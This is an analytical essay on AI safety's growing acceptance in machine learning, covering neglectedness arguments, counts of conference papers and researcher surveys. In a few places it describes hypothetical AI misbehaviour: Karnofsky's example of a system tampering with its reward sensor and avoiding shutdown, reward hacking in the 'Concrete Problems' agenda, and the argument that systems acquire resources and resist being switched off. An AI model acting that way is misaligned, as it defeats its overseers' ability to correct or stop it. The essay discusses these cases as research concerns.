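# The growing acceptance of AI safety in machine learning and the value of further safety work

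## The argument and the ideas behind it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems. It developed largely outside mainstream machine learning, the university departments, conferences and companies where such systems are developed. One part of it, alignment, tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety research has since become more accepted. Advocates used to encourage people to join the field partly because so few others had, but as the field grows, each new person may achieve less than the last.

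In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky described large potential harms from AI and explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, would make them a priority. Authoritarians or terrorists could misuse AI to develop enormously powerful technologies. A capable system could also cause harm by accident if it pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly. Karnofsky's example is a system that learns by reinforcement, choosing its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. Confined to a video game, it learns to play well. A much more capable system with more freedom to act could instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being shut down. This would correctly solve the problem as stated, but it would be nothing like what anyone wanted. Karnofsky did not think that these risks applied to the AI systems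 of the time, and he thought a global catastrophe by accident fairly unlikely. He considered the risks a priority because the stakes were so large and so few people were working on the problem.

That second consideration recurs throughout the early appeals. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called the work "mostly neglected" and put total funding well under $10 million a year. Karnofsky called the cause "highly neglected" and noted how little overlap there was between the few organisations devoted to it and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said in 2016 that any company in the office buildings outside a random city, perhaps one running a publicity campaign for a razor blade, had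 more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. According to the post, numbers like these helped make AI safety look like the best thing to work on. The field has since grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 620 full-time jobs in technical safety work alone, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI.

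### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Why should the size of a field matter to someone deciding whether to join it? The usual answer comes from a framework for comparing problems that Karnofsky began to develop around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours later presented, according to the encyclopedia entry *ITN framework*. The quantity of interest is the good that one more unit of resources would do, where a unit may be a year of someone's labour or a dollar. Nobody can estimate that directly for a problem like AI risk, so the framework splits it into three factors:

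- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first two factors scale and solvability. It describes scale as how good it would be to solve the problem, solvability as the fraction of the problem we would expect to solve if the resources devoted to it doubled, and the third factor as how many resources the problem already receives.

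The last factor accounts for the size of the field. One more person increases a field of 100 people by 1%, but a field of 1,000 by only 0.1%. If a 1% increase produces the same progress in both cases, the newcomer to the larger field does a tenth as much good. The 80,000 Hours scoring table reflects this by giving a problem with 100 full-time staff a score of 8 and one with 1,000 a score of 6, where every two points stand for a factor of ten.

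That calculation assumes that returns are logarithmic, so that going from 100 people to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern for a whole problem area, because people take the best opportunities first and leave harder or less rewarding ones to those who come later. Its example is the mass immunisation of children, which is an extremely effective way to improve health but a less likely top choice for the next donor, because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. If returns follow some other curve, the formula still holds, since it is true by definition. But tractability then changes as the field grows, so you can't work out how far the value of a newcomer has fallen from the headcount alone. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant that also covers constant and increasing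 returns.

People use the word "neglectedness" in different senses. In the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, it sometimes means the result of the whole calculation. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines it as the good that one additional person working on the problem would do. Others tend to treat a problem as no longer neglected once a solution is in sight. Both usages appeared around a discussion that Rockwell (2023) opened in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, after hearing informed people suggest that AI safety might no longer be neglected. Eli Rose replied that the term should refer to the resources invested in a problem, and that tractability should cover the chance of success. This sense fits the formula and distinguishes how much the field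 has grown from how well it is doing.

A field's small size is only weak evidence that good work remains to be done. People may avoid a problem because nothing can be done about it. So 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on those it would affect. It thinks society places little value on future generations.

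### Marginal, average and counterfactual value

The formula gives a marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of work, given what others are already doing. Average value is the total good done divided by all the units of work, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that a swimming pool would have ten serious accidents a season without a lifeguard. One lifeguard prevents eight of them, and a second prevents one more. The average is four and a half accidents prevented per lifeguard, but a town deciding whether to hire a third should expect that lifeguard to prevent less than one. Similarly, safety research could have achieved a great deal per person so far while a newcomer adds little. It could also have achieved almost nothing so far and still offer newcomers excellent opportunities.

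Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. Suppose someone clears the snow from a shared path at eight in the morning, and a neighbour would otherwise have done it at noon. A marginal calculation usually takes the work of others as given, which would make the clearing worth a whole day of safe walking. Once we allow for what the neighbour would have done, its counterfactual value is four hours. One of 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb for judging neglectedness is to ask how likely someone else is to step in if you don't work on the problem.

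A 2019 estimate shows how these quantities differ for AI safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, the interviewers asked Gleave, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, to imagine a world with no separate safety movement. He put the chance that advanced AI, if built, would pose a significant risk of harm in that world at 60 to 70%. He guessed that this might fall to 30 or 40% if the safety community kept growing at its existing pace, but stressed that he was very unsure of his numbers. The difference of about 30 percentage points is the counterfactual value of the whole movement, beyond what ordinary researchers would do unprompted. Dividing it by the number of people in the movement would give the average value per person, but neither figure measures how much one more researcher would add.

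### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Concern about severe risks from AI has spread through mainstream machine learning.
2. Concern leads more people to work on safety.
3. Those people work on the same risks as an additional person would.
4. More work on a problem lowers the value of a further unit of work on it.
5. So further AI safety work is worth less than it was before.

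The first two premises are separate because people can worry about a problem and do nothing about it. Carl Shulman made this point in reply to Rockwell. He wrote that what mattered was whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem as such, and lead governments to give it priority over competing goals. As a warning, he wrote that Covid-19 had not ended the neglect of the very worst pandemics, though one might have expected it to.

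The premise about working on the same risks is needed because how neglected a problem is depends on how broadly it is defined. A narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one that contains it, as 80,000 Hours illustrates with malaria and global health. It therefore insists on using the same definition to assess how much a problem matters and how many resources it gets. AI safety is unusually hard to define in this way because much ordinary research, such as work to stop noise from breaking a system, improves the product as well as its safety. The field is very large if all such research counts, but small if it includes only people whose stated aim is to control systems far more capable than today's. Some work also helps with a problem by accident. Most of the progress against the causes of ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers who were studying something else, so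 a count of self-described ageing researchers would miss most of the useful effort.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated condition, that importance and tractability do not rise enough to offset the fall in neglectedness. The value of a further unit of work is the product of these three factors, and growth in the field directly lowers only neglectedness. Someone could accept all four premises and reject the conclusion by arguing that safety researchers now have better systems to study, or colleagues more willing to use what they produce.

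### Diminishing returns and displacement

People who make this argument may have either of two mechanisms in mind, and one supports a much stronger conclusion than the other.

In the diminishing-returns version of the argument, all of a newcomer's work adds to the total, but it adds less value than earlier work because others have already taken the best projects. The value of further work declines gradually and may stay well above zero.

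Displacement, which economists call crowding out, happens when one party's work leads another to do less of the same work. A newcomer may then add almost nothing, even if many excellent projects remain, because a company or a university group would otherwise have carried out the newcomer's project. If one more unit of work is worth *m* when everybody else's effort stays fixed, and others withdraw a share *d* of a unit in response, the counterfactual value of the newcomer's unit is (1 − *d*) × *m*, provided that the displaced people do nothing useful for safety with the time they save. Diminishing returns lower *m*, and displacement raises *d*. When *d* reaches 1, the newcomer's work makes no difference, however high *m* is.

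Gleave's 2019 interview with AI Impacts contains the ideas behind both versions of the argument. He said that a few people working on safety then could be "extremely high leverage", especially if they got the rest of the field to pay attention. He also described a feeling among AI researchers that such work was premature, since hundreds of times more people would naturally work on the problem nearer the time. If those people use up the good projects, further work has diminishing returns. If they would have done today's projects anyway, today's work only gets those projects done sooner. Gleave took the prospect of more researchers as a reason to lay foundations they could use, rather than as a sign that early work was pointless.

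Optimism about AI does not by itself support the displacement version. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even with no additional intervention from the people who then worried most about the long-term future. Someone could give a figure like that because they expect others to solve the problem or because they think there is not much of a problem to solve, and only the first reason bears on displacement. Gleave separated the two when AI Impacts asked him to weigh his reasons for optimism. He gave about 40% of the weight to doubts about the arguments for catastrophe, 20% to the expectation that AI researchers would solve the problems in the natural course of their work, and another 15 to 20% to the expectation that people would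 pay more attention as the problems came closer.

### A lower value is not yet a low one

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that an additional unit of AI safety work is worth less now than in, say, 2015. It doesn't show whether that work is still worth a lot, or whether the same person or dollar would do more good elsewhere. Those questions depend on how valuable the work is now, which can't be inferred from the decline alone. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues at length that the field is less neglected than the early figures implied. On whether this changes the priority of the cause, its answer is "Probably not", because the field remains tiny compared with the investment in making AI more capable. The post also warns against "naively announcing victory", which could discourage the investment that the trend depends on.

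Several of those who replied to Rockwell drew a similar distinction. Jackson Wagner suspected that people who called AI safety "non-neglected" often meant only that it was no longer automatically the best cause to work on, whatever a person's talents. Linch tried to work out when AI safety would stop being a better cause than preventing catastrophic pandemics. If AI safety is ten times as good a cause in importance and tractability combined, and the world spends about $1 billion a year on preventing such pandemics, then with logarithmic returns an extra dollar does equal good in both causes when spending on AI safety reaches $10 billion a year.

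Linch estimated actual spending on AI safety in 2022 at about $300 million. On the same assumptions, a dollar for AI safety would then have done about 33 times as much good as a dollar for pandemic prevention. At $10 million a year, roughly the ceiling that 80,000 Hours gave in 2016, it would have done 1,000 times as much. So the value of a further dollar could fall by a factor of thirty and still leave AI safety far ahead. But the same growth in spending would have reversed the ranking for someone who thought AI safety a tenth as good a cause as pandemic prevention, instead of ten times as good. On that view, a dollar for AI safety would have done ten times as much good as a dollar for pandemic prevention in 2016, but only a third as much in 2022. Linch also pointed out that the comparison treats spending on pandemics as fixed, which is probably wrong.

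## How far safety has entered mainstream machine learning

The argument starts from the premise that concern about severe risks from AI has spread through mainstream machine learning. This could mean that more researchers privately think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or that more of them publish research on the risks. It could also mean that institutions support such work, as when a conference hosts a workshop or a government sets up an institute, or that researchers can raise the concern with colleagues or journalists without damaging their reputations.

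Private concern, institutional support, respectability and published research don't always go together. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still spend a career on image recognition. A doctoral student may write a paper on stopping chatbots from helping with dangerous requests because it is a good topic, and have no opinion about extinction. Published research matters most to an argument about the marginal value of further safety work, because a newcomer can no longer be the first to do it. The other three matter mainly because they may lead to more work later.

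### From 2014 to the first government institutes

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the best and worst outcomes of such systems were so far apart that alignment research had to be done before they were built. The same year, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the worry in terms more familiar to engineers. A system that optimises for some things will often push everything else to extreme values. A car whose only objective is to arrive quickly will drive dangerously, because its objective doesn't include the passengers' safety.

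Conferences first made room for the subject in workshops, the smaller meetings that run alongside the main programme. A workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference in January 2015 included work on how to keep a highly intelligent system open to correction. In June 2016 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted one called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. That month, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley also released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which in Roytburg and Miller's account turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. It set out five problems:

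- avoiding negative side effects, such as breaking things on the way to a goal
- preventing reward hacking, such as the sensor tampering in Karnofsky's example
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people can't check everything it does
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those in training

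Researchers could work on any of these with ordinary experiments, whatever they thought about superintelligence. By 2019, AAAI had a workshop explicitly devoted to AI safety.

Governments took up AI safety later. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United Kingdom launched an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced one of its own. A year later the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. Governments also backed a shared scientific assessment. Its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), found that no existing technique could give quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose models, and acknowledged that its contributors still disagreed about the models' capabilities and risks and about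 how to reduce the risks. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat of its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so their support for studying the risks does not imply that they agree on how large the risks are.

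### The growth in published research

Two critics of AI safety, Silva and Oduro (2026), made the most detailed count of safety research at the main conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, they argue that the field has drawn attention away from the harm AI already does, particularly to Black communities. To test this, they collected 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, supplied 76.5% of the papers, three natural language processing conferences supplied 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society supplied 2.5%.

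Silva and Oduro defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They chose this fairly narrow definition because it matches the one leading AI companies use in their safety policies. They classed work on making narrower systems robust or explainable as reliability, and usually counted research on social bias in language models as ethics.

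Language models then sorted the papers in two stages. A first model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a later stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one that had been dropped. This left 3,172 candidate safety papers. A later version of the model reread these with longer instructions and scored how central safety was to each, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182.

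The number of confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so the share of accepted papers is a better measure than the number. That share rose about thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, with the largest increase between 2023 and 2024. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025. Of the safety papers, 97.1% appeared at the machine learning and language conferences.

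A second count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers only the three largest machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) but starts a year earlier and runs into 2026. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of those accepted. The two counts agree closely where they overlap:

| Year | Ten conferences | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
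| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | – | 999 (8.3%) |

The figure for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place in December. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supported the second count with a grant, so supporters and critics of the field have arrived at much the same numbers. But both counts used nearly the same four classes and models from the same company, so their agreement is little evidence that another definition would give the same result.

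Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the established safety community, which is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the subject has entered the mainstream. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on a list that the second team compiled. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had such a link. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference.

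### How reliable the count is

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running samples through a second model, Google's Gemma 4. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. Most papers pass the second test, so the labels would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first decision and only 0.46 for the second.

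One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. The author sided with the original model on centrality in 29 of 34 cases, but on the first-stage decision in only 12 of 30. All 18 first-stage errors were papers that the model should have dropped, which is less worrying than wrongly dropping papers, since the first stage was meant to let too many through. The share of papers that passed the first stage also rose in step with the share that passed both, so a quirk of the second stage can't have produced the trend. Nobody has checked for papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

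A more basic limitation is that the models were given only titles and abstracts. Authors write abstracts to make their work appealing, and what is appealing changes. If safety became a fashionable framing in 2024, some papers would have been counted because their authors described familiar research in new words. Papers that discussed the risks only in the body could have been missed. Silva and Oduro therefore describe their figures as a measure of what a field puts forward. How much of the thirteenfold rise is relabelling is unknown. Finding out would probably require reading full papers, which they plan to do for a sample.

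Both counts also leave out workshops and preprints, where much of safety research appears. They measure how much of the mainstream works on safety, but would greatly understate the size of the safety field.

### Other definitions, other totals

Research databases have no settled definition of "safety". The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main repositories, so people who count safety papers must decide for themselves what to include.

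Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety or ethics keywords, then asked a language model whether each match was about either subject. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, about 2.8% of the total. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers are 3.1% of their total. On their own, these percentages make the definition seem to matter little.

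But the two studies largely counted different papers as safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the earlier study's safety papers in their own collection, and their first stage had classed only 27.3% of them as safety. It had put 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. The earlier study's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification of systems, and its keywords also picked up papers that use safety terms in another sense. The studies agreed far more on ethics, where they put 81.1% of the matched papers in the same class.

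Counts that reach beyond conferences find more safety research, but its share of all AI research has stayed flat. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, some twenty times what Silva and Oduro found over a period of the same length. It uses a definition broader than existential risk, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the main themes. Research of this broad kind grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but remained about 2% of all AI research, the same share as in the earlier edition. Much of the recent growth has come from China. The Observatory's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024 show Chinese output rising by 365%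 and American output by 66%, though the United States still produced more.

Broad safety work has been a small and fairly steady part of AI research for years, while narrow safety work has grown from almost nothing to one in sixteen papers at the leading conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, would object to counting only the narrow kind as safety. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. They argue that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, and that a focus on extinction puts off researchers who could contribute. On that view, much of safety was already in the mainstream. However, the argument about marginal value concerns severe harm, so the narrow counts are more relevant to it.

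### What researchers believe

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey of 2024. In 2016 and again in 2023, respondents considered a future with machines that can outperform people at every task without help. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows the answers that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports for the first survey and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* for the later one:

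| Effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

In 2016, the main machine learning conferences accepted hardly any papers on preventing the worst outcome from AI, although the median researcher already gave it a 5% chance. The median was still 5% in 2023. Researchers did become more pessimistic in other ways, as the median chance of an extremely good outcome halved and that of a moderately bad one rose. But the growth in papers after 2023 doesn't seem to have followed a sudden change of mind about the worst outcome, since many researchers had taken the possibility seriously for years while working on something else.

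According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full write-up of the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts noted in a summary of the results that the same people often had both high hopes and serious fears.

The latest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, may show a rise. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, that 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or a permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, with a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median is comparable with the 5% of earlier years only if the wording was the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the 2023 survey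 used four versions of the question, one of which had already produced a median of 10%. Even if the rise is real, AI Impacts measured it after the jump in papers between 2023 and 2024, so it can't have caused the jump.

### Who answers

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed its survey to researchers at 18,459 working addresses, and 15% replied. In 2024, about 10% did. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how common that worry is.

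Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to put a size on this in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 10%. Suppose that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If *p* is the true share of worried researchers, then their share among the replies is

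3*p* ÷ (3*p* + 1 − *p*)

For this to equal 40%, *p* must be about 18%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large, but even then nearly one researcher in five would hold the concern. In the newest survey the median was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. The same correction would reduce that half to a quarter.

AI Impacts compared the response rates of different groups of researchers and found most of them similar. This is some evidence against response bias, but comparing groups can't show whether respondents and non-respondents who are otherwise alike hold different opinions. Another participant in the discussion suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each around $100, which might persuade indifferent people to take part. A constant bias would do little to distort the trend in concern, because it would affect every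 edition of the survey. But AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023 as in 2022, so part of any change between those years may come from a change in who was invited.

### Agreeing that a risk exists and giving it priority

In a 2016 survey, 47% of respondents thought AI safety should have more priority than it then had. In a separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% said the same. Support for safety research therefore seems to have grown well before the number of safety papers did, and before the public alarm of 2023.

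The two figures are not strictly comparable. The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which few engineers would oppose. Its question was also about priority "relative to today", so a person who wanted the same amount of safety research in both years might answer differently as the field grew. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying that safety deserved more priority. Two thirds of researchers favoured more safety work when, even on the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition, it made up about 2% of AI research.

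Researchers' concern in 2016 also differed from the one that had led people such as Yudkowsky to the subject. The survey that year covered the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems could speed up research, including AI research, until progress became far faster than before. Only 29% of respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be right. Many of those who gave extinction a 5% chance must have had some other route to it in mind, or none in particular. Respondents in 2023 had other worries too. AI Impacts asked about eleven specific scenarios for the next thirty years, and at least a third of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

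Surveys by other organisations point the same way, though they ask different questions. In a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% if nobody introduces further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The match with the newest AI Impacts median is a coincidence, because the MIT study set its threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a severe cyberattack might pass on cost alone. The study also treated the size of a risk separately from the obligation to address it. The initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines obligation as how far an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk, so an expert can rate a risk highly and still think the obligation falls on somebody else.

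The strongest and most recent sign of a change in priorities is a survey that Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, respondents to an AI Impacts survey had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Majority support for slowing down would be a much firmer commitment than agreement that safety deserves more attention, because it means giving something up. But answers depend heavily on the terms of the question. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, and a researcher who favours a general slowdown may still oppose one that only her own employer observes.

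### Saying it in public

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* and explained that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. By September 2026, employees of the leading AI companies were voicing such concerns under their own names. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

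Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, followed with filmed interviews of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Safety team members discuss these risks as part of their job, so the interviews don't show whether researchers in other areas, such as image generation, still hesitate to bring up extinction with their supervisors.

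## How concern spreads among researchers

Concern can spread when more researchers come to believe that a risk is serious, or when those who already believe it start to say so and to work on it. A good argument may change what researchers believe, while a grant can change what they work on without changing their minds, and those who came for the grant may leave when it ends.

### A theory of intellectual movements

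Sociologists have studied how contentious ideas win over a field. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat the process as something like a social movement. In their account, a scientific or intellectual movement is an organised effort to change what a field studies or how it studies it, using practices that the field regards as contentious. It is political in a broad sense, because success would redistribute attention, jobs and money. They offer four propositions:

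- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the direction of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get funding, jobs and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when they have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns people in the field already have.

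Four things helped concern about AI safety spread among researchers. Stuart Russell, a prominent researcher, warned about systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Donors provided money, and workshops and training programmes gave researchers places to meet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented philosophers' worries as problems that engineers could study with experiments.

The match is weak evidence for the theory, though. The propositions describe only what makes success more likely, and Frickel and Gross offered them as a starting point based on selected cases. Some advocates also knew the theory. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, interviewed Frickel about it while heading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science, and that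 the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances to support them. A movement whose leaders have taken such advice will resemble the theory partly by design. Frickel said the theory was still under development as a practical recipe, and he wanted studies that compared movements across disciplines and countries.

### Argument and personal contact

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, explained concerns about AI safety to 97 AI researchers in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. In the invitation, Gates asked how active AI researchers saw AI and the future of the field. As Gates later pointed out, the invitation did not mention AI safety, so people who already worried about the subject had little special reason to accept.

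In *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, Gates discussed two main arguments with the researchers, one about the difficulty of alignment and one about instrumental incentives. The second is that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Gates also asked whether the researchers were interested in working on alignment, and followed up five to six months later.

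These interviews help separate the effect of argument from the effect of experience, because the follow-up came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT therefore can't explain any change of mind that the follow-up recorded. But there was no comparison group who had spent an hour discussing something else, and people may overstate how much a friendly conversation affected them. A change in what the interviewees later published would be firmer evidence.

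Conversation is slow, but a small team could talk to a whole field. An hour with each of the 18,459 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey would take one person about nine years of full-time work, or ten people about one year. A bigger obstacle may be how researchers see the person talking to them. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment advocates as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

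### Endorsement by eminent researchers

An eminent supporter can remove some of that suspicion. Most researchers don't have time to examine every unusual claim, so they look at who makes it. An endorsement also shows junior researchers that they can take the claim seriously without looking foolish.

In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media concentrated on public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. She pointed readers to a survey of opinion by the blogger Scott Alexander, which included only full professors with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. A list selected this way can show that a view is respectable but not how common it is. In 2023 the movement gained a more prominent supporter in Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Silva and Oduro quote him as telling *Rolling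 Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

The most careful measurements of how eminent scientists affect a field come from biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 leading life scientists died between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research, and their median age at death was 61. The economists used software that groups papers by content to identify the small subfields around recent papers from each scientist's laboratory. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had survived. Publication in the two groups had followed the same path before the deaths, which makes it more plausible that the deaths caused the later differences.

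Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the gain had made up for the loss. The extra papers were also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

Few of the 452 dead scientists had been in a position to keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. But papers by non-collaborators rose more after the deaths of more eminent scientists, by about 13% in subfields where the scientist's citations were above the median and by about 4% in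 the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders don't like to challenge a leading figure, though they warn that this comparison shows only a correlation.

If the same is true of machine learning, a few famous sceptics could have held back safety research without opposing any particular project, and a famous convert could have encouraged it. This is a considerable extrapolation, because the study measured what happens when a leading scientist disappears, not when one changes their mind. The study also cautions against applying its results to fields with a different structure.

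### Open letters

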